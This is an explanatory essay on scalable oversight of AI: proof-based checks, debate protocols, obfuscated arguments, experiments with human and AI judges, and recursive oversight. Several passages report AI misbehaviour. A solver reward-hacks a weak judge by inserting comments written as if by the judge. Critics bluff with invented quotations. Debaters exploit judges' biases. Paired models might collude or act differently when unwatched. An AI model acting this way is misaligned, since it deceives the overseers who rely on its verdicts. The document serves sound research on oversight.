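Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum brought the idea to machine learning with self-proving models. Such a model learns to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier. For example, if it says that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 is 12, it could add that 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12. The verifier confirms this equation and checks that 12 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any number that divides both 84 and 60 also divides 12, so no common divisor is larger than 12.

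An overseer can use ordinary accuracy figures to judge how often a model is right on average, but not whether a particular answer is right. A self-proving model's answer comes with a check that limits the chance of a wrong answer passing, whatever prover is used and however badly it was trained. Training affects how often the model manages to prove its correct answers, which an overseer can measure on sample questions. If the model fails to prove a correct answer, the overseer goes without that answer but isn't misled.

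### Where human judgment gets in the way

These methods require a fully specified computation. Many claims instead depend on human judgment, such as whether a clinical trial was well designed or whether a contract clause is fair. The theory treats this judgment as an oracle, a source that the prover and verifier can query but not inspect. A lawyer can rule on clause 12, but the verifier has no formula for that ruling to evaluate at a number such as 7.

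*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states that the main theorems about interactive proofs, including Shamir's, are false once the computation can consult such an oracle. Suppose an AI system writes a contract of 10,000 clauses that is acceptable only if a careful lawyer would approve every one. If one clause is bad, a lawyer who reads 100 at random has a 1% chance of seeing it. Questioning the AI about the rest doesn't help, because only the oracle, here the lawyer's own judgment, can show that the AI is lying.

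Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite a 2025 proof that no method of questioning a single prover can work efficiently for every computation with an oracle, which here stands for human judgment. They also quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which considers results about interactive proofs irrelevant to AI safety unless they still hold with an oracle. That standard is a little too strict, because some important claims need no human judgment, but it is right for contracts, research plans and most policy advice.

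### How debate narrows a dispute

A second AI system can solve the lawyer's problem by reading all 10,000 clauses and pointing to the bad one. This is the basic idea of debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and one model's win is the other's loss.

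The judge can decide a debate without hearing every argument. Suppose Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate is now about how long an expedited passport takes, which the judge can look up. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up her claim that Alaska was best.

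Counting primes shows how this works for a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six. In each round she must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. At least one of them must be wrong, and Bob points to it.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
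|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 primes | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 primes | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 primes | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 prime | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and check that 15 is 3 × 5. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute about all the numbers below 2^300 takes 300 rounds. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

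Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets a judge who can make only quick checks settle any problem in PSPACE. Alone, the judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If one model offers an answer, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check, and each further round of replies adds harder questions. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the judge relies on an oracle.

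The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible statement, and that the judge always rules correctly on the final point. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. Their hopes rest on the simpler claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in any particular setting.

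They also acknowledged that human judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe and may have to rule on words they don't understand. Suppose Alice says the first mistake in an enormous proof is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. She can't switch to a different lemma when Bob defends this one, because she has already accepted everything before it. The dispute eventually shrinks to a single inference, such as whether one unfamiliar statement follows from three others. A judge might check its logical form without knowing the subject, but could also miss a hidden flaw.

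Other claims depend on many weak pieces of evidence together. A debater can state a total and let the opponent challenge any part of it, which works well if the pieces add up, but it is less clear what happens when they interact. Some questions will also be too hard to settle within the time limit. A debater should then be able to win by saying so and defending that claim, or else the judge will hear confident answers that nobody can support.

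### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which can make lying easier than refuting a lie. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know it is there. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with prime numbers and note that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

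Suppose N is a 600-digit product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. Both debaters know from the Miller–Rabin test, a fast procedure, that N is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice still claims that N is prime. To support this, she divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root of N, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

Bob knows that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false, but to find the false one in every round he would have to factor N, and nobody has published a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he has a 10% chance of picking the right range, and Alice then splits the range he picked into ten more. After 300 rounds, his chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10^300. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so lying takes her almost no effort.

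In this case the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test and ignore the debate, but most questions have no such shortcut. The judge may then be unable to tell a long true argument from an obfuscated false one. The judge also can't rule against Alice whenever Bob suspects a flaw but can't find it, because Bob could then defeat every sound argument by claiming to suspect one.

### Writing out the whole argument

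In a 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem with doubly-efficient debate, named after the doubly-efficient proofs that inspired it. Alice writes out every step of her argument in advance, Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side has the advantage even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Alice can no longer rely on ranges of possible factors, because she would have to list every candidate and show that it doesn't divide N. There are around 10^300 candidates, so she could never finish.

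The judge may also be a group of people who disagree. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and tells Alice to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice leaves one out and predicts that 75% of human raters would agree it is flawed. If Bob challenges her, the researcher asks human raters whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

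The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the argument. It grows with K², where K measures how much small shifts in human judgment can change the conclusion. But even when K is 1, the published protocol requires Alice's predictions to be accurate to within about one part in 600, and checking one prediction takes roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The proof shows that the number of ratings is limited, but an overseer would have to find out how much accuracy to give up to make that number practical.

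The larger restriction is that a person with enough time must be able to check the whole written argument. Debate therefore suits a long contract or a literature review, where the overseer mainly lacks time. It doesn't help the doctor with the retinal photographs, because no written list of steps would let the doctor see what the system detects. Debate also requires a lot of work from the honest side. A model that writes software, for example, would have to explain every line of its code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

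### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate lets Alice go back to splitting a claim into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. The work proceeds in rounds:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true and how these probabilities fit together.
3. Alice picks a part and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low.
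4. Alice splits that part in turn, and they continue until a part is small enough for a human to judge.

Alice gains when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and gains more if the error is large. In every round except the last, the protocol finds Bob's errors by comparing his new figures with his previous ones. In the last round, it compares his figures with the human's verdict.

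This removes the incentive to obfuscate. When Alice splits the false claim about N into ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten parts is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the part is true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She could do better only if she knew something about where the factor is, and in that case the flaw would not be hidden from her.

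But a dishonest Bob can say the same things about a true claim. Suppose the claim needs all ten parts to be true, and they are. Bob insists that the claim is false because exactly one part is wrong, and he again gives each part a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the claim but only ten percentage points off on each part, so an honest Alice has little to expose.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover's argument to be stable. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a modest number. An argument that needs all ten of its parts has ρ = 10. But if a drug counts as effective when most studies support it, and two-thirds do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so ρ is only 4.

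If an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim, but an honest Bob can still counter a false one. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but the need for stability makes prover-estimator debate a poor fit for mathematical proofs, which usually depend on every step. The paper suggests that future protocols could use Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

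The first version of the theorem, from 2025, was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one part is true given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, repaired the theorem by using the separate probability of each part, and co-authored the corrected version from July 2026.

Even the corrected theorem gives a weak signal to train on. With ρ = 4 and a depth of ten rounds, it guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only about one four-millionth of the most she could win in the last round. The upper bound on the computing Bob needs also grows with the number of parts Alice splits each claim into, by a factor of about a billion for ten parts, so she has to use only a few. And because the guarantee is an average over many questions, Alice may still give false answers to some of them without being caught.

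### How few judgments are enough

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes that last weakness with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the parts. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues with that part.

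Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most do not. Then at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of these by checking a single paper at random. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, a single error could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol doesn't allow her to rely on such a thin margin.

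At each level, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of continuing to follow the lie, so his chance of following it through all d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024. At that rate, the overseer would need about 3,070 debates, each ending in one human judgment, to have a 95% chance of catching a false claim. A complete check would take about 9.5 billion judgments if each claim split into 99 parts at every one of the five levels.

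The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method that can only ask the oracle questions can use far fewer than ρ^d human judgments. Better debating rules won't get around this limit. To get by with fewer judgments, the overseer would need an argument that splits into less sensitive parts, or a further assumption about how human judgment works.

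The judge's task looks much lighter if Bob can find any error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation with about a million simple logical steps. Bob needs 20 bits to say which step is wrong. The judge reads those 20 bits plus three more, for the step's two inputs and its output. For a computation of a billion steps, the judge reads only 33 bits. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits in any debate.

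These figures assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. Bits are also a poor measure of human time. Checking one logical step takes a second, but a yes-or-no verdict on whether a clinical trial was flawed could take a specialist all day.

### Doing without the second debater

Debate requires an honest opponent about as capable as the liar. Chen and colleagues doubt that overseers can count on having one, and have returned to questioning a single prover. Their protocols avoid the impossibility result by covering only some computations, such as those whose conclusion stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong.

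Suppose an AI system reviews 100,000 research papers and reports that most support a claim. It predicts a human verdict on each one, and its conclusion would survive errors in any 1% of them. One of the protocols then works like this:

1. The system commits to its full list of questions and answers by publishing a short fingerprint, much as a forecaster seals a prediction.
2. It gives a cryptographic proof that its conclusion follows from the answers on that list.
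3. The overseer picks 200 answers at random, confirms that they match the fingerprint, and puts the same questions to people.

If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. About 1,400 checks would reduce it to one in a million. A list of ten million answers would need the same number of checks, because the number depends on the fraction of wrong answers, not the length of the list.

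This trade is attractive to an overseer who doesn't trust the second model. The cryptographic proof protects only against provers with limited computing power, so it assumes the AI can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are safe against provers with unlimited computing power, but these need more work from the overseer.

They suggest that people can often make a computation more tolerant of errors by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with careless slips, but not when everyone asked shares the same mistaken belief.

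The second kind of protocol needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle must behave like a simple polynomial that can be evaluated at any point. An overseer can put a database into this form, but nobody knows how to do the same for a person's judgment. Both kinds of protocol also require the overseer to be able to describe the computation in advance, so they don't cover tasks that only the AI knows how to do.

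### Honest debaters can still steer the judge

A debate can lead a judge to the correct verdict and still mislead them about other things. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that there are usually many ways to win with true statements. For example, a model arguing correctly to a hospital that a drug works could choose all its evidence from one company's trials. The hospital would reach the right conclusion about the drug but might also form too high an opinion of the company.

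In doubly-efficient debate, the predictions of one debater, Alice, only have to be accurate to within a small margin. She can shift them up or down within that margin without losing, and the pattern of shifts can carry information unrelated to the debate. Each shifted prediction reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Their remedy is to let Bob look for errors that lean in the same direction across several rounds. This makes consistent bias harder to introduce but gives the judge more work, and it addresses only this form of steering. An overseer who needs only a yes or no could avoid much of the problem by having one person judge the debate and another, who sees only the verdict, act on it.

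### Which assumptions an overseer can test

Sensitivity is among the easiest of these assumptions to test, because it depends on how the parts of an argument combine, not on whether they are true. For a majority vote, anyone can work out how many errors would reverse the result. For a more complicated analysis, the overseer can change 1% of the answers at random and see whether the conclusion changes. Passing this test is weaker evidence than the theorems require, because the conclusion must also survive changes to the most damaging 1% of answers, which a random sample may miss.

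An overseer can also test the judges by giving them small final disputes whose answers are known. These should include some in which the false side is the one most people expect. Asking different people the same question shows how much their verdicts vary, which determines how many ratings a disputed step needs.

The overseer can measure how well Bob detects flaws by planting errors in Alice's arguments, as with human reviewers. Ordinary planted errors won't show how well a protocol handles obfuscation, but a test based on the primality example could. The overseer multiplies two large secret primes and has Alice argue that the product is prime. Only the overseer knows which of her claims are false. If Alice does well in these debates, she can probably also benefit in other debates from flaws that Bob can't find.

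In prover-estimator debate, the overseer can use Alice's average payoff to test whether training has made her honest, because the theorem gives the payoff to expect if it has. But when the payoffs are as small as one four-millionth, the overseer would need a vast number of debates to tell whether training had worked. The test also assumes that Bob is playing nearly as well as he could. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest training Bob several times for every update to Alice.

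It is much harder to show that two models will keep opposing each other. They might learn to cooperate or, if they are copies of one model, overlook the same flaws. Planted errors can reveal blind spots that the overseer thought to test for, but a pair that behaves well in tests could still behave differently when its answers have real consequences.

Most of the theory also assumes that the oracle's answers are true. At best, the theory guarantees that a debate reaches the conclusion people would have reached if they had judged every step carefully. If all the experts are wrong about how a metal corrodes, two honest debaters could convince them that a waste store is safe, and every check within the debate would pass. The overseer would need evidence from outside the debate, such as measurements of the metal.

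## What experiments with debate have found

The theorems about debate assume that honest debaters can expose lies and that judges rule correctly on whatever remains in dispute. Researchers test these assumptions on questions whose answers they know. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it, but nobody argues the other side.

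In most early experiments, debaters argued about a long story, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted. Debates of one or two turns didn't help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that longer debates between people made judges more accurate than consultancy did. Akbir Khan and colleagues got similar results with language models in 2024, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training models to win such debates helped the judge further. Zhang and colleagues note that human consultants often misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence, and that an opponent can correct this by quoting the evidence. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see everything. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried this in 2024 with math, coding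 and logic questions, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

### People who started with the wrong idea

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people across five versions of an experiment. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read an argument about them, and chose again. In one pair, the true statement was that 1970s US policy on supersonic aircraft limited an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which made the false statement seem more plausible.

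In the main version, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In the consultancy version, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultant argued for the false statement half the time, so a participant who always believed the consultant would have scored 50%.

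The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy is low. Of the 92 people, 38 chose correctly before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did afterwards, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than tossing a coin. If a judge picks the true statement 57.6% of the time, the judge's choice is evidence of only about 1.36 to 1 for the chosen statement. That would raise the probability of a claim from 10% to about 13%.

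An overseer could get more accurate judgments from the same debates by asking judges how confident they are and keeping only the confident judgments. Among people who had read a debate, including some who were about to discuss it in a group, 61% were right. Of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. A stricter cutoff of 85 raised this only to 75% and left 28% of the judgments.

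Juries did better than single judges. Carro and colleagues calculated how small groups of participants would have decided by voting, giving more weight to confident members. These votes were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, since people in the discussion groups were right 63% of the time before talking and 62% after.

### AI models as judges

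Training a model can require far more verdicts than people have time to give, so developers would also like to use AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Three other commercial models showed no significant change, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

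The commercial models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information. An overseer who skipped the debate and asked Claude Sonnet 4 directly would have been right 85% of the time, far more often than the people who read the debates. But this depends on the model answering honestly, and overseers want debate for cases where they can't assume that.

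Panels made up of copies of one model judged debates poorly. Carro and colleagues told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true belief and others from a false one, then had them discuss the debate as judges in panels of three. A copy that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that was alone in holding the wrong answer. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

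Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% with discussion. Those judges also had different personas, so it's unclear which kind of variety helped. Simply adding judges made no reliable difference, probably because their errors were correlated.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. In their format, a proposer answers a question, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The questions were programming problems and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that require working out a rule from examples. The judge could see the whole problem. In the baseline, there was no critic, and the proposer defended its own answer rather than an assigned one.

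The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong answers. The last two columns, from a review of the judge's correct verdicts, show how often it had checked the answer itself instead of just summarizing what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
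|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The judge's false-pass rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking once it had a critic. Because both conditions were missing in the same pairings, the experiment can't show whether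 either would be enough by itself. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first pairing's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Rebuttals had no measurable effect. The whole gain came from the critic's first statement, and in the pairings that benefited, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94–99% of the time. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not help as much as a critic, which suggests that the gain came from independent criticism rather than extra computing.

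Elasky and colleagues later added math problems in *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026) and described the dividing line as a minimum level of ability in the judge. A commenter on the same post objected that this format is closer to a grader with extra help than to a debate, because the critic can agree with the proposer and both can win, and the researchers accepted the point. The result is still useful, since an overseer may need only a good independent critique, but it doesn't show what happens when a debater gains by misleading the judge.

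### Training models to win

In training, a debater learns whatever wins, whether or not it is honest. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training a model on an AI judge's verdicts. The researchers compared three kinds of reward:

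- In the baseline, the judge read the solution and decided whether the final answer was correct.
- In debate, a critic first argued against the solution. The same model played both roles, and the critic earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost.
- In the third version, a program compared the final answer with the true one, which gave a rough ceiling for the other two.

On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and true answers. Its two-point gain over the baseline is small and comes from only seven training runs.

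The results after accuracy peaked matter more, because a developer who has no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training. In the baseline, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. According to Google DeepMind's blog post of the same name, a single model trained directly on an AI judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge in every setup the team tried.

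Debate had this effect only after the researchers penalized long critiques. Before that, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The researchers think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like these. But a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may also exclude good criticism. Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems and rarely said that a solution was right, despite instructions to confirm correct ones.

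Kenton and colleagues also tried a much weaker judge, which had to answer in under 50 words without reasoning first. The critic bluffed this judge with invented quotations. When the solver was allowed to reply, its accuracy improved a great deal, coming close to what it had reached under the normal judge without a reply.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less reassuring results. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. A developer who only wants a better solver might tolerate the loss of completeness, but an overseer who relies on the verdict could not. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differed partly because Wells's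 team used easier problems, which its model could almost always solve, and then restricted the model's reasoning to make them harder.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates the pressure of training with less computation. A model wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and the researchers examined the solutions the judge rated highest. On programming problems, choosing the judge's favorite solution lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but also choosing the most damaging critiques made no clear difference. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with Lean proofs. The study used only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed small effects.

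The more elaborate protocols from the theory have had much less testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe incentive problems in the first complete trial of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, even though they designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions.

### What sways human judges

A debater trained against human judges could learn to exploit their biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, add jargon or logical fallacies, or take advantage of first impressions. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

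Overall, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), more than the 7.6 points by which Carro's judges exceeded chance after a debate. Only 30% of participants could tell which side's arguments the researchers had manipulated. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect, although training would also select the arguments that work.

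Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Some of this gap may come from differences between the stories, because that side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. An overseer can avoid the problem by showing each debate in both orders to different judges. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Asking every judge to name the evidence behind a verdict might therefore help, though the judges who did so unprompted may have just been more careful.

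Knowing the AI's answer can also bias a judge. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answers, knew that these were usually right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and some treated finding no evidence against it as confirmation. They were right about 74% of the time, but would have scored 75% by accepting every answer.

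Recchia and colleagues also ran a smaller trial with GPT-3.5, which scored 75% alone. People who could question it scored 69%, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73%. These models are old and the arguments lasted only one turn, so the results are weak evidence about longer debates. Still, the researchers knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten a leading model that was free to choose which answer to defend.

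### Why the results conflict

Differences in what the judges knew explain much of the disagreement. When the judge can't see the story, the judge learns something new from every honest quotation. Carro's human judges knew little about the technologies, so they could also learn from the debaters. When the judge already has all the facts, a debater can help only by pointing out something the judge has overlooked, which requires a critic who is better at finding errors.

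How much debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. A consultant that must defend the wrong answer half the time is easy for debate to beat, because trusting it is no better than guessing. A model that defends its own answers is much harder to beat if it is usually right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A judge who accepts 85% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones makes the correct decision 83.5% of the time, so accepting everything looks better, at 90%. But the judge accepts 765 right answers and only 30 wrong ones, so 96% of the accepted answers are right. An overseer who can tolerate rejecting some right answers should therefore compare false-pass rates (the share of wrong answers accepted) as well as overall accuracy.

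The conflicting results on rebuttals probably reflect how honest the critics were and how well the judges could check them. Elasky and colleagues had not trained their critics to win, so a reply had little to correct. The weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment faced a critic that had learned to bluff, and the judge could not easily catch the bluffs alone. Experiments without training show how a debate works before any model has learned to exploit the judge. They can miss both the benefit that Kenton and colleagues saw and the damage that Wells and colleagues saw, because both developed during training.

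All these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers needed the answers to score the verdicts. This leaves out the claims for which overseers most need debate. Kenton's normal judge could solve about two-thirds of the math problems by itself, so it could often check a solution by working out the answer. In Elasky's experiment, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles unaided and still benefited from a critic, but it could test a proposed rule against the examples in the puzzle. A judge deciding whether a waste store will leak in 5,000 years has no such examples.

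Because researchers know the correct answers in these experiments, they can also see whether a new prompt or word limit makes verdicts more accurate. An overseer judging claims that can't be checked sees only which debater won.

### A test to run before relying on debate

An overseer can at least find out whether a debate setup fails on claims with known answers before using it on harder ones:

1. Collect claims on the same subject that the overseer can settle but the judges can't, such as the results of unpublished experiments. Include false claims that the AI produced by mistake, not only planted errors.
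2. Divide judges at random into four groups. One sees only the AI's answer, one also sees the AI's defense of it, one sees the answer with a single critique, and one sees a full debate. Where there are two sides, vary which speaks first.
3. Record how often each group accepts false claims and how often it accepts true ones.
4. Check that the critic, working alone, is better at recognizing errors than judges who see only the answer. Ask the judges what they checked for themselves.
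5. Repeat the test with a debater that is trying to win from the wrong side. For example, have it write 50 arguments for each false claim and use the one that best persuades a separate set of judges.

The test needs about 290 false claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the false-pass rate from 30% to 20%. AI judges would cost less than human judges, but Carro's results show that they can respond to the same debates very differently from people. The overseer should also repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the debaters.

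Before seeing the results, the overseer should decide what share of false claims judges may accept. Suppose 80% of incoming claims are true, judges accept 85% of those, and the overseer wants 99% of accepted claims to be true. By Bayes' rule, judges can then accept at most about 3.4% of false claims. Carro's single judges chose the false statement 42% of the time after a debate, so a setup like theirs would far exceed that limit.

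## Recursive oversight: splitting a judgment into smaller ones

In recursive oversight, an overseer splits a judgment into parts, has AI helpers assess them, and combines the results. If a part is still too hard to assess, the overseer splits it again. The method is called recursive because each level relies on the one below it, down to questions that a person can answer alone. It covers the whole judgment, whereas the judge in a debate rules only on the points that two opposing models choose to dispute.

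Suppose a publisher wants to know whether an AI's two-page summary of an 800-page novel is accurate, but has no time to read the novel:

1. AI helpers summarize each of the 40 chapters.
2. People read a few chapters, chosen at random, and compare them with their summaries.
3. Helpers combine the chapter summaries, eight at a time, into five longer sections. People check some of these against the chapter summaries without opening the novel.
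4. The publisher compares the two-page summary with the five section summaries.

The publisher can trace a claim in the summary, such as that the sister stole the money, down to a section, a chapter and finally a page. Omissions are harder to catch. Chapter 3 might mention that the brother is left-handed, which turns out in chapter 38 to prove that he forged a letter. A good summary of chapter 3 could leave this out, and the final summary might then blame the wrong person even though every chapter summary was accurate. To prevent this, the helpers would have to go back to the early chapters once they knew what to look for.

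In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize novels this way. The people who judged its work had not read the whole books, and its summaries were as good as human ones for about 5% of the books. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the approach now matters more for material such as huge code bases and years of records.

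### Training a model on the combined judgment

Developers can also use the combined judgment to train a model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a cycle called iterated amplification:

1. A person takes a hard question, such as which of two transit plans is better, and asks smaller ones, such as what each plan would cost and whom it would serve.
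2. Copies of a model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers into a verdict.
3. The model trains to give that verdict directly, without the person or the other copies.
4. The person repeats the process with copies of the improved model.

At first the model's answers are useless, so it learns only what the person can do alone. After that, the person working with several copies of the model should do slightly better than one copy, which gives the model something to learn from in each round. The model learns from the verdict but not from the steps that led to it, so it may reach its own answers in a completely different way. An overseer therefore can't treat those steps as an explanation of a later answer.

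Christiano and colleagues tested this on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle is repeated, for example, 40 times. This splits into finding where the item is after 20 shuffles and then following it through 20 more. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not evidence about whether people can split up real problems.

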